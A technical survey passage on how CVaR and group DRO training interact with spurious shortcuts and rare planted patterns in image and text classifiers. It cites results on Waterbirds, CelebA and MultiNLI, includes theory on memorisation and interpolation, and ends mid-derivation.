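$R$ is the pattern's *signal-to-noise ratio*, which measures how far the pattern stands out from the ordinary variation in the same pixels. $u$ is the error that the true features leave. A model that uses only those features outputs $1-u$ on average on the target class, where the label is 1. The pattern can add at most about $u$ to that output. If the true features predicted the label perfectly, $u$ would be zero and the model would not use the pattern.

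The next table gives $D$ as a percentage of $u$ for a target class of 6,000 images.

| Carriers | $R = 10$ | $R = 500$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 29% |
| 100 | 8% | 81% |

When the pattern is strong, the first hundred images that carry it produce most of the possible effect. Yang and colleagues call this a phase transition at zero frequency, although the curve is steep but continuous whenever $R$ is finite. If the pattern occupies pixels that are otherwise always the same, such as the black corners of an MNIST image, then $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$ is zero, $R$ is infinite, and $D$ jumps to about $u$ as soon as $q$ is above zero.

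A toy experiment supports the idea that noise affects whether networks learn a rare feature. In *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to separate two crescents of points in a plane. They added a third coordinate that carried no information and was zero for every point except one. Of the networks they trained with different seeds, 82.6% learned to use that coordinate. When they added random noise to it across the training data, the figure fell to 41.4%.

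Without regularization and with $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 0$, the linear theory predicts that the faintest mark has as much effect as the strongest, but the real networks learned strong patterns much more readily. A likely reason is that gradient descent learns faint features slowly and training stops before they are fully learned. The theory also assumes unlimited data with a fixed share of carriers, so it leaves out a network's extra freedom to fit individual images. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the theory extends to neural networks.

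Findings differ on whether better models are safer. Bombari and Mondelli (2023), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, prove for two simplified models of neural networks that memorization of irrelevant features weakens as generalization improves. This fits the role of $u$, since better true features leave less for a pattern to explain. But Hartley and Tsaftaris saw stronger memorization in a network with 92% validation accuracy than in one with 72%. They tested few images on the more accurate network, and the two networks also differed in architecture, so the comparison is weak evidence against the theory.

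### Remedies

As with the pink background, the training data contain no counterexamples to reweight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried methods that don't require knowing what the spurious feature is.

*Weight decay* adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared size of the model's weights. In the linear model, this affects the fit in the same way as adding $\lambda$ to both noise variances, so it reduces $R$ sharply when the pattern's own noise is low. For example, if $\|x_{\text{sp}}\|^2 = 5$, $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2 = 0.1$, $\|x_{\text{inv}}\|^2 = 1$, $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 = 0.5$ and $q = 0.01$, then $D$ falls from about 0.067 without weight decay to about 0.013 with $\lambda = 1$. The true features' contribution shrinks proportionally much less, from about 0.67 to 0.40. Adding random noise to the training inputs works similarly.

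At a well-chosen strength, both methods lowered the spurious score in real networks and raised accuracy on marked images, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. Neither removed the effect completely. They work by penalizing features that appear in few examples, so they penalize a true feature of a small minority just as much.

Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training step, did not reduce the spurious score without also reducing accuracy. The limit usually applies to the combined gradient of a batch, so it shortens the step without changing each image's relative influence, including a carrier's.

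Hartley and Tsaftaris found that three other common methods, dropout, data augmentation and batch normalization, failed to prevent a network from learning a feature in a single image. They also suggest that these methods make such learning more likely. With data augmentation, for instance, their average memorization score in CIFAR-10 rose from 0.018 to 0.13, possibly because the network saw many altered copies of the marked image. However, these averages exclude images with scores of zero or below, and the difference in Fashion-MNIST was not significant. The evidence that these methods fail to prevent memorization is stronger than the evidence that they increase it.

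Yang and colleagues tried two ways to make networks that had already learned the strongest noise pattern forget the carriers, but the spurious scores stayed close to their original values. One method continued training without the carriers for another 70 passes through the data, as long as the original training. The other used *influence functions*, which estimate how the network's weights would have differed if the carriers had been absent. Once a network has learned the pattern, the remaining data do little to change it, because the pattern doesn't appear there and so never causes an error.

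Removing the right examples before training avoids this problem, but someone has to find them first. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) remove part of the training data and report state-of-the-art results on earlier benchmarks where the spurious features were identifiable. Those benchmarks differ from this case, where only three of 60,000 images carry the pattern.

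*Differential privacy* is the only remedy here that comes with a guarantee. It requires that adding or removing the data of one person, or a small group, changes the probability of any resulting classifier only slightly. A network trained this way cannot depend much on three marked images. The guarantee requires adding random noise during training, which Yang and colleagues point out can reduce accuracy significantly. Differential privacy also works against CVaR, which gives a few examples more influence.

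### What CVaR would probably do with the carriers

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of CVaR or DRO on a rare planted pattern, so the following is inferred from the ERM experiments.

ERM already learns these patterns, and ordinary accuracy barely changes when it does. In terms of case B, the rare shortcut does almost no harm on common examples, and every objective selects the spurious predictor. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) suggests how a network can limit this harm. It found that a small number of neurons strongly affected training performance on minority examples and had little effect on the majority. A tail-focused objective is therefore unlikely to determine whether a network can learn a strong planted pattern, but it could change how quickly the network learns the pattern and how heavily it relies on it.

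The pattern's effect depends on how much weight its carriers, the images that contain it, get in training. At $\alpha = 0.05$, CVaR gives an image in the worst 5% twenty times its ordinary weight and gives every other image none. Suppose the pattern itself doesn't make an image harder to classify. Since Yang and colleagues chose the carriers at random, each has about a 5% chance of being in the tail before the network learns the pattern. Its expected weight is then the same as under ERM, but its actual weight varies much more. With three carriers, there is an 86% chance that none is in the tail, in which case CVaR gives the pattern no weight at that point in training. If all three are in the tail, they count as much as 60 ordinarily weighted images. In the linear model with $R = 500$, this would raise the pattern's effect from 11% to about 71% of its maximum.

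The strongest noise pattern probably makes images harder to classify, since it reduced accuracy even for networks trained without it. Training images with this pattern would tend to start with high losses, so CVaR would give them extra weight. A network could lower those losses by learning to recognize a zero through the noise, but using the noise itself is likely to be easier, because it is identical on all of these images and they are all zeros. Tail-focused training therefore seems most likely to do harm with this pattern.

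The evidence on whether carriers have high or low losses is mixed. Research on *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker plants a pattern, often finds that networks learn the planted examples easily. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses this for defence by looking for planted examples among those with the lowest losses. But such attacks usually involve many more planted examples than the one to three carriers here, so the network trains on the pattern far less often in our case.

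One result from Hartley and Tsaftaris points the other way. They measured an image's *self-influence*, which is how much training on the image changes the network's prediction for it. When they added the "A" to the MNIST image with the lowest self-influence, its score rose from $10^{-13}$ to 75,000, about the same as the most influential image scored with the mark. The score sums the squared size of the image's gradients during training, and these are near zero when the loss is near zero. The marked image therefore probably had a substantial loss at some stage, even though it was easy without the mark. They report this for only one easy image.

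In an earlier paper, *Measuring Unintended Memorisation of Unique Private Features in Neural Networks* (2022), Hartley and Tsaftaris expected networks to learn a unique feature more readily when it appeared on a hard image. The later results support this only weakly. Self-influence and memorization had a correlation of 0.43 in MNIST and none in Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. If networks don't learn the pattern much better from hard images under ERM, the harm from CVaR would have to come mainly from the extra weight it gives those images.

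Even a short period of high weight on the carriers early in training could have a lasting effect. Once a network uses the pattern, the carriers' losses fall and they drop out of the tail, but this wouldn't undo what the network had learned. When Yang and colleagues trained without the carriers in their deletion experiment, the pattern's effect remained after 70 more passes. If the network did start to lose the pattern, the losses on hard carriers would rise and CVaR would give them weight again.

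The closest experimental evidence comes from *adversarial training*, which minimizes the loss under the worst small change to each input. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Weng, Lee and Wu in which networks that were more robust to such changes were also more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. Worst-case training can therefore increase reliance on a planted pattern. This result may not apply to CVaR, which only reweights the inputs rather than altering them.

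One could test this directly, with little compute, by repeating the MNIST experiment with three to ten carriers and training with CVaR at several values of $\alpha$. One version would place the pattern on random images and another on the highest-loss images. If the reasoning above is right, CVaR should raise the spurious score most when the carriers are hard images, and should have little effect or lower the score when the carriers are easy and the pattern is faint.

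## Birds, faces and sentences: training on the worst group

Tail-focused training has its strongest results against common shortcuts, which, unlike planted patterns, come with counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with group DRO on three datasets with known shortcuts. Compared with carefully tuned ERM, test accuracy on the worst group rose by 28 percentage points for birds, 41 for faces and 11 for sentence pairs. Gains this large also required keeping the networks from fitting every training example.

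### Three shortcuts and their counterexamples

In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds are over an ocean or lake and 95% of the landbirds are over a forest. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and gender is a shortcut because few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used negation to create contradictions, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are a shortcut.

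| Dataset | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

Combining labels and shortcut values as in Waterbirds gives four groups in CelebA and six in MultiNLI.

The shortcuts differ in strength. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) report in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* that 98% of the men in CelebA have dark hair, as do 76% of the women. Being a man is therefore strong evidence of dark hair, but being a woman is only weak evidence of blond hair. In MultiNLI, about 76% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions.

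### How the group weights change

The worst group can change during training, so Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight $w_g$ for each group and update the weights along with the network. The weights start equal and sum to 1. Each training step has three parts:

1. Choose a group $g$ at random, with the same probability for every group, and then choose an example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$ and raise the group's weight by setting $w_g \leftarrow w_g\, e^{\eta_w \ell}$, where $\eta_w$ is a step size. Then divide all the weights by their sum.
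3. Adjust the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss, scaling the step by the group's new weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, w_g \nabla \ell$.

In practice they use small batches instead of single examples. The extra computation adds less than 5% to the training time.

Suppose three groups have a loss of 0.1 and a fourth has a loss of 2.0, with $\eta_w = 0.1$. If training visits each group once per round and the losses stay fixed, the fourth group's weight rises from 25% to 29% after one round, 69% after ten and 94% after twenty. In real training, its loss would fall as its weight grew. Once all four losses were equal, every group's weight would be multiplied by the same factor, so the percentages would stop changing. The fourth group would keep its high weight until another group had a higher loss.

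If all the weight goes to the 56 waterbirds on land, each of those images counts about 86 times as much as under ERM. Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex in the parameters, the algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so the evidence that the algorithm works for them is experimental.

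### Three training regimes

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on the birds and faces, and BERT, a language model, on the sentences, with both already pretrained on other data. They compared ERM with group DRO under standard training, a much stronger $\ell_2$ penalty (the weight decay described earlier) and early stopping. The stronger penalty was 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. Early stopping meant one pass through the images, whereas standard training took 300 passes for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA.

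The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Regime and dataset | ERM, training | Group DRO, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Waterbirds | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard, CelebA | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard, MultiNLI | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong $\ell_2$, Waterbirds | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Strong $\ell_2$, CelebA | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
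| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard training, both objectives produce networks that fit even the worst group almost perfectly, which is close to the tie in case C. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement here. That describes CelebA and MultiNLI well, but on Waterbirds the gain is 17 points, much more than the sampling error of about two points. The small remaining losses, or the order in which the network learned its features, may still have mattered there.

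The strong $\ell_2$ penalty lowers ERM's worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3%. A network under this penalty can't fit all the training data, and ERM lets it misclassify most of a group that makes up about 1% of that data. Group DRO under the same penalty classifies 97.5% of its worst group correctly in training and 84.6% in testing. The gain therefore comes from both the penalty, which makes individual images harder to memorize, and the objective, which stops the network from misclassifying the rare group instead.

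Early stopping has a similar effect. After one pass through the training data, group DRO's test accuracy on the images is higher than its training accuracy, perhaps because Sagawa and colleagues recorded training accuracy while the network was still improving. On MultiNLI, early stopping worked but stronger $\ell_2$ penalties did not, so the right kind of regularization depends on the network or the task.

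Average test accuracy changed little. With early stopping, group DRO lost between 0.6 and 2.8 points compared with ERM, and with the strong penalty on Waterbirds it gained 0.9. A network that gets 85% of the waterbirds on land right must be using features of the birds, because the test images are new and it couldn't reach that accuracy by remembering details of the 56 training images. It is therefore much closer to a true predictor with respect to the background.

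### Extra pressure on small groups

Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalize less well. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that depends on the group's size $n_g$:

$$\max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\} .$$

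The term estimates how much higher the group's loss will be on new data. It doesn't depend on the network, so it has no gradient of its own, but it changes which group counts as the worst. They chose $C$ by trying several values on validation data.

On Waterbirds the best value was $C = 2$, which makes the term 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land. If the large group has an average loss of 0.25, the small group's loss must fall to about 0.02 before the two are equal with the term added. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C = 4$, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse as a result. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how well they generalized, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

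The adjustment gives the most weight to the group that a network can most easily fit by accident. It helped here when combined with a strong penalty, but it might do harm without one.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often and leave the weights fixed. After tuning each method on validation data, Sagawa and colleagues got these worst-group test accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
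|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

On the image datasets, equal sampling achieves nearly 90% of group DRO's gain over ERM. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the groups and giving the rare ones more weight, with a smaller improvement from group DRO's changing weights. On MultiNLI, equal sampling does slightly worse than ERM, apparently because it gives the rare group so much weight that the model does worse on others.

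### Unknown and badly drawn groups

Group DRO needs a known shortcut and labelled training data. It also needs group labels in the validation data to choose the penalty, the stopping time and $C$. This tuning was easier than usual on Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues made the validation set more balanced than the training set. They expect tuning to be noisier when the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

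Some later methods need fewer group labels. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) leave the trained network unchanged and rescale its outputs, using a smaller held-out set with group labels. Training on CVaR needs no group labels in the training data, although the problem is harder without them.

The groups don't have to be perfect. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which gave 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% using gender itself and 37.8% for ERM. But lipstick is closely related to gender, so choosing it required a good idea of the shortcut in advance.

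Badly drawn groups can remove the benefit entirely. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two equally common values of a shortcut, $S = 0$ and $S = 1$, and two labels, $Y = 0$ and $Y = 1$. In one group, $S = 1$ always goes with $Y = 1$, while $S = 0$ goes with either label equally often. In the other group, $S = 0$ always goes with $Y = 0$, while $S = 1$ goes with either. If the latter group has weight $w$ and the former has weight $1-w$, then

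$$P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}1) - P(Y{=}1 \mid S{=}0) = \left(1 - \frac{w}{2}\right) - \frac{1-w}{2} = \frac{1}{2} .$$

The shortcut is equally informative however the groups are weighted. Each group contains counterexamples that the other lacks, but it also contains examples that support the shortcut, and group DRO can't separate the two kinds of example.

They then deliberately chose bad groups in CelebA. One contained 65,487 dark-haired men, all 22,880 blond women and 22,880 dark-haired women. The other contained all 1,387 blond men, 1,387 dark-haired men and the remaining 48,749 dark-haired women. With these groups, group DRO's worst-group test accuracy fell from 86.1% to 42.9%, almost as low as ERM's 40.1%.

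The CelebA case is less hopeless than the equation above, because putting about 69% of the weight on the group with the blond men would make hair colour independent of gender. Group DRO probably didn't reach that weighting, because blond men are only 2.7% of their group and their errors have little effect on its average. Getting 60% of them wrong would add just 1.6 points to the group's error rate.

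Zhou and colleagues' remedy, group-conditional DRO (GC-DRO), gives extra weight to the worst groups and to the highest-loss examples within each group. The weighting within groups is in effect a version of CVaR. With the same badly drawn groups, GC-DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 82.9%, but average accuracy fell from 95.8% to 89.3%. On MultiNLI, also with badly drawn groups, its worst-group accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 69.7% for group DRO.

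They also tried a more natural partition, on the task of classifying tweets as hateful, abusive, spam or normal. They grouped the tweets by four varieties of English, regardless of label. GC-DRO reached 48.4% on the worst combination of variety and label, compared with 35.2% for group DRO and 34.3% for ERM. In all these experiments, however, Zhou and colleagues chose between models using correctly drawn groups in the validation data, so GC-DRO still depended on someone knowing the shortcut.

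### Changes within the minority and wrong labels

Correct groups don't help much if the rare group looks different in new data. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) tested this in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* by changing only the minority group. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set wore no glasses and those in the test set all did. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 89.3% on the original data. The network had presumably learned to recognize the blond men in the training set rather than blond hair on men in general.

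Jo and colleagues' method lets each group's distribution change, as well as the weights on the groups. It takes the list of numbers that the network computes from an image just before its last layer, shifts that list in the direction that raises the loss most, and trains on the shifted version. The largest permitted shift is $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so a waterbird on land can move about eight times as far as a landbird on land. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the changed CelebA data to 72.1%, better than group DRO but 18 points below its own result on the original data.

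Jo and colleagues' results also exposed labeling errors in the original Waterbirds dataset, where three landbird species have the label "waterbird". They trained on a minority that contained only waterfowl, such as mallards, and tested on one that contained only seabirds, such as gulls. Because of the labeling errors, group DRO scored 91.7%, slightly higher than the 90.6% it got on the original data. After they corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original data, and changing the minority between training and testing lowered accuracy, as expected.

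These wrongly labelled birds are outliers, and group DRO can give them too much weight. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" belongs to the smallest group, where each image can have up to 86 times its ordinary weight. Neither the bird nor the background predicts that label, so the network has to use some accidental feature of the image to fit it. Wrong labels in the test set also lower the measured accuracy of a network that recognizes such a bird as a landbird. Differences of two or three points on the original Waterbirds dataset are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

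### Group DRO and newer methods

On the standard versions of these datasets, newer methods have hardly improved on group DRO. Jo and colleagues compared it with their own method and eight others. The highest worst-group accuracy was 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.0% on CelebA, while group DRO reached 90.6% and 89.3%.

The comparison is less favorable when the minority groups are very small. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested five correction methods on nine versions of five image datasets. Eight of the nine versions had 800 training images, with eight in each minority group. Delzer and Bender first trained a ResNet-18 with ERM and then applied each method to that network.

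- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a subset with equal groups.
- *P-ClArC* estimates the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the shortcut, and removes it.
- *RR-ClArC* uses the same kind of estimate but penalizes the network for reacting to that direction.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) alters training images until the network changes its answer. A teacher checks whether the correct label has really changed, and the images where it hasn't go into the training set.

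Averaging their worst-group test accuracies over the nine versions gives the following.

| Method | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 22.3% |
| DFR | 35.8% |
| P-ClArC | 47.9% |
| Group DRO | 48.4% |
| RR-ClArC | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 63.4% |

Group DRO still more than doubles the accuracy of the uncorrected network, but CFKD and RR-ClArC do considerably better. Unlike any reweighting method, CFKD creates new counterexamples when the data contain too few.

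This ranking is tentative for several reasons. Group DRO normally trains a network from the beginning, but here it had to correct one that had usually fitted its training data perfectly. CFKD's teacher was a network trained on unbiased data, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. Bender also appears to be one of CFKD's developers. Most of the validation sets had two images per minority group, which is far too few to choose settings reliably. On one dataset, for example, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with automatically generated ones, even though the generated labels were mostly wrong for one of the minority groups.

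Those automatic labels came from *spectral relevance analysis*, which clusters images by the regions that most influenced the network. The method worked well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, but Delzer and Bender got no usable labels for gender in CelebA. Group DRO therefore still depends on people labelling complex shortcuts by hand.

### A rare shortcut inside a group

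None of these experiments planted a rare feature in a few members of a group, so we can only infer how such a feature would affect group DRO. Averaging over a group should dilute the feature's influence, but the amount of dilution depends heavily on the group's size.

This example applies the losses from case B to Waterbirds. The true predictor has a loss of 3.0 on $k$ hard images that have a photographer's stamp, and 0.1 on everything else. The spurious predictor uses the stamp and has a loss of 0.2 on every image. If all the stamped images are in one group of $n_g$ images, the true predictor's average loss in that group is $0.1 + 2.9k/n_g$. Group DRO selects the spurious predictor when this average exceeds 0.2, which happens when more than about 3.4% of the group has the stamp.

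| Objective and position of the carriers | Carriers needed to select the spurious predictor |
|---|---|
| ERM, anywhere | 166 |
| Group DRO, among about 3,500 landbirds on land | 121 |
| Group DRO, among 56 waterbirds on land | 2 |
| CVaR with $\alpha = 56/4{,}795$, anywhere | 2 |

Group DRO is nearly as resistant to the rare shortcut as ERM when the shortcut's carriers are in a large group, but when they are in the smallest group, it is as vulnerable as CVaR set to protect a minority of that size. CVaR responds to two hard carriers in any group, while group DRO responds only if they belong to a small one. Dividing the data into smaller groups would increase the risk, and with one example in each group, group DRO would minimize the single highest loss.

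A strong $\ell_2$ penalty should reduce the danger without necessarily removing it, as weight decay did with the planted patterns. Worst-group test accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test images would rarely contain the stamp.

Delzer and Bender came across a natural case in a dataset of tissue samples. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and in their training data all of these showed healthy tissue. Spectral relevance analysis grouped images by this bar instead of by the difference in colour between hospitals, which was the shortcut they were looking for. The images with the bar were in one of the large groups, so group DRO should have given them little extra weight, but Delzer and Bender didn't measure how much any of the corrected networks relied on the bar.

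GC-DRO would undo much of this protection. With the settings Zhou and colleagues used for the badly drawn CelebA groups, it can give a single image up to 50 times its ordinary weight, even in a large group. The extra weight within groups improved accuracy on the blond men, but hard examples that contain a rare shortcut would receive it too.

Jo and colleagues' method might work better, because it trains on shifted versions of the images instead of only reweighting them. The worst shift for an unstamped waterbird could be towards what the network computes from a landbird's stamp. If the permitted shift were large enough, training on the shifted waterbird would supply the missing counterexample.

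## Networks that fit every training example

Under standard training, group DRO did not improve results on faces, where the network classified nearly every training photograph correctly with either objective. Researchers use the term *interpolation* for when a network fits every training example. All the training losses are then close to zero, so a tail-focused objective has almost nothing to reweight. Many different networks would fit the data equally well, and the training procedure's bias determines which one it finds.

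Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, gave some examples a fixed extra weight during training. They found that the weights influenced the network early on but mattered less with each pass through the data, as long as the network could separate the classes.

### Why the weights fade

Case C of the worked example divided every loss by 100, which left CVaR's choice unchanged. A real classifier instead lowers its losses by raising its outputs, and this changes the ratios between the losses.

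Take two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and let the *margin* $z$ be the classifier's output multiplied by the label, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. The log loss is $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, which is close to $e^{-z}$ when the margin is large. An example with weight $w$ then contributes

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln w)} .$$

A weight of $w$ therefore acts like a fixed deduction of $\ln w$ from the margin. If each waterbird on land counts 86 times as much as usual, the deduction is about 4.5, which is most of a margin of around 5 but less than 1% of a margin of 500.

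When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the log loss keeps enlarging its parameters, and their direction approaches that of the *max-margin classifier*, the one whose smallest margin on any training example is largest for parameters of a given size. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, give a simple reason why fixed example weights don't change this limit. Giving an example a weight of three is equivalent to including three copies of it, and copying an example doesn't change any classifier's smallest margin.

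A similar argument applies when the weights depend on the losses. The ERM, CVaR, χ²-DRO and group DRO objectives all lie between the highest training loss and that loss divided by $n$. Dividing a loss by $n$ is like adding $\ln n$ to the margin, and $\ln n$ is only 8.5 for the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. For parameters of a given size, the best classifier under any of these objectives therefore has a smallest margin within about 8.5 of the largest achievable. As the margins grow, the difference between the objectives becomes negligible.

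### Larger models, worse minorities

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested what happens as a model grows past the size it needs to fit its training data and becomes *overparameterized*. On CelebA they varied the width of a ResNet-10 from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds they trained a linear classifier on between 1 and 10,000 random features, computed from the output of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 for each image. In both cases they weighted the examples so that every group counted equally.

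| Dataset and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, large widths | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, best model that fits all the data | 0% | 42.4% |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the largest model. ERM's worst-group error was over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every size. Reweighting helped the small models a lot but barely helped the large ones.

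Sagawa and colleagues simulated 3,000 training examples to find out which properties of the data matter. Each example had 100 true features, equal to the label plus noise, and 100 spurious ones, equal to a second attribute plus noise. This attribute matched the label in 90% of the examples. The noise variance was 100 in the true features and 1 in the spurious ones. The best small model had a worst-group test error of 28.5%, while the worst-group error of very large models levelled off at around 55%. When they replaced the spurious features with pure noise, a large model did best.

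The harm depended on the majority's share of the data and on the ratio of the noise variance in the true features to that in the spurious ones. When the majority's share was 50%, so that the attribute carried no information about the label, large models beat all the small ones on the worst group. Small models did better only when the noise ratio was 1 or more.

Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that training tends to find solutions that memorize few examples. A model *memorizes* an example when it fits that example using accidental details that don't help with any other. A rough count using the simulation's settings shows how this could work. The average of the 100 true features has the wrong sign in about 16% of examples, so a model that relied on it would have to memorize about 476 of the 3,000. The average of the spurious features almost never misidentifies the attribute, so a model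 that relied on it would have to memorize only the 300 minority examples.

| Simulated data | To memorize, using true features | To memorize, using spurious features |
|---|---|---|
| 90% majority, clean spurious features | 476 | 300 |
| 50% majority, clean spurious features | 476 | 1,500 |
| 90% majority, equally noisy features | 476 | 681 |

Only the first row favors the shortcut. A real model can combine both kinds of feature, so the exact point where it switches will differ.

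This mechanism requires counterexamples for the network to memorize, and a rare planted pattern has none. That may be why larger networks weren't consistently more susceptible to the patterns Yang and colleagues planted.

### What it costs to memorize an example

Sagawa and colleagues formalized the argument in a linear model with one true feature, one spurious feature and a large number $N$ of noise features. When $N is large enough, each example's noise vector is almost at right angles to every other example's, so the model can raise its output on one training example while barely changing its output on the others.

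Memorizing examples makes a model's parameters larger. If the noise in each example has squared length $v$, raising one example's margin by 1 adds about $1/v$ to the squared size of the parameters. The max-margin classifier is the smallest classifier that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. A model that uses the spurious feature has a squared size of at most a constant plus a multiple of $n_{\min}/v$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples. A model that uses only the true feature has a squared size of at least a multiple of $n/v$, because noise in that feature leaves a fixed share of all $n$ examples short of the required margin. When the minority is small enough, the model that uses the spurious feature is smaller.

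The resulting theorem covers an extreme case in which at most one example in 2,001 belongs to the minority, the minority has at least 100 examples, and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the true one. In this case, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. Without noise features, a reweighted model can keep that error below a quarter even with such a small minority. Sagawa and colleagues point out that real networks may rely on a shortcut for other reasons, such as the true rule being more complex.

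The same cost calculation applies to a rare shortcut. Suppose $k$ hard images share a photographer's stamp with squared length $s$, and the true features leave each of them short of the required margin by the same amount. Memorizing them separately costs $k/v$ per unit of margin, but the stamp can raise all of their margins together for $1/s$. The cheapest combination gets a share

$$\frac{ks}{ks+v}$$

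of the missing margin from the stamp. If $s$ is a tenth of $v$, this share is 9% for one carrier, 23% for three and 50% for ten. The bias against memorization therefore favors a feature that several rare examples share, even when that feature is useless elsewhere. The training weights don't appear in the formula, so in this model a tail-focused objective would neither cause the reliance on the stamp nor prevent it.

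### Why discarding the majority worked

Giving a minority example extra weight doesn't make it harder to memorize, but discarding majority examples means that a model relying on the true features has fewer examples to memorize.

Suppose we keep all 300 minority examples in the simulated data but only 300 of the majority. The network now has to memorize fewer examples if it relies on the true features (about 95) than if it relies on the spurious ones (still 300).

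Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples from the real datasets until every group was the size of the smallest. That left 3.4% of the training data in CelebA and less than 5% in Waterbirds. On CelebA, a large network trained on the remaining photographs had a worst-group test error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, a small one. Their average errors were nearly equal, at 11.1% and 11.3%. When trained on the reduced datasets, larger models did better than smaller ones both on the worst group and on average.

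Discarding data leads to a higher average error than ordinary training. A large CelebA network trained with ERM on all the data had an average error of only 4.6%. Discarding data also requires group labels, as group DRO does.

Its effect on a rare shortcut would depend on which group contains the images with the shortcut. If three of the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land have a stamp and we keep 56 images from that group at random, there is a 95% chance that no stamped image remains. If the three are among the 56 waterbirds on land, all three remain, and their share of the training data rises from 0.06% to 1.3%. Yang and colleagues' linear analysis suggests that the network would then rely more on the stamp.

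### A theorem about reweighting

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) study *generalized reweighting*, their term for all methods that train on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at each step. The class includes ERM, fixed weights, group DRO and the usual ways of training on CVaR.

Their simplest theorem covers linear regression trained by gradient descent on the squared loss. It assumes that the training inputs are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many features as examples. If the training loss goes to zero, the parameters converge to a solution that depends on the starting point and the training data but not on the weights given to the examples.

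The proof rests on the form of each training step. With parameters $\theta$, step size $\eta$ and weights $q_i$ that may change over time, the update is

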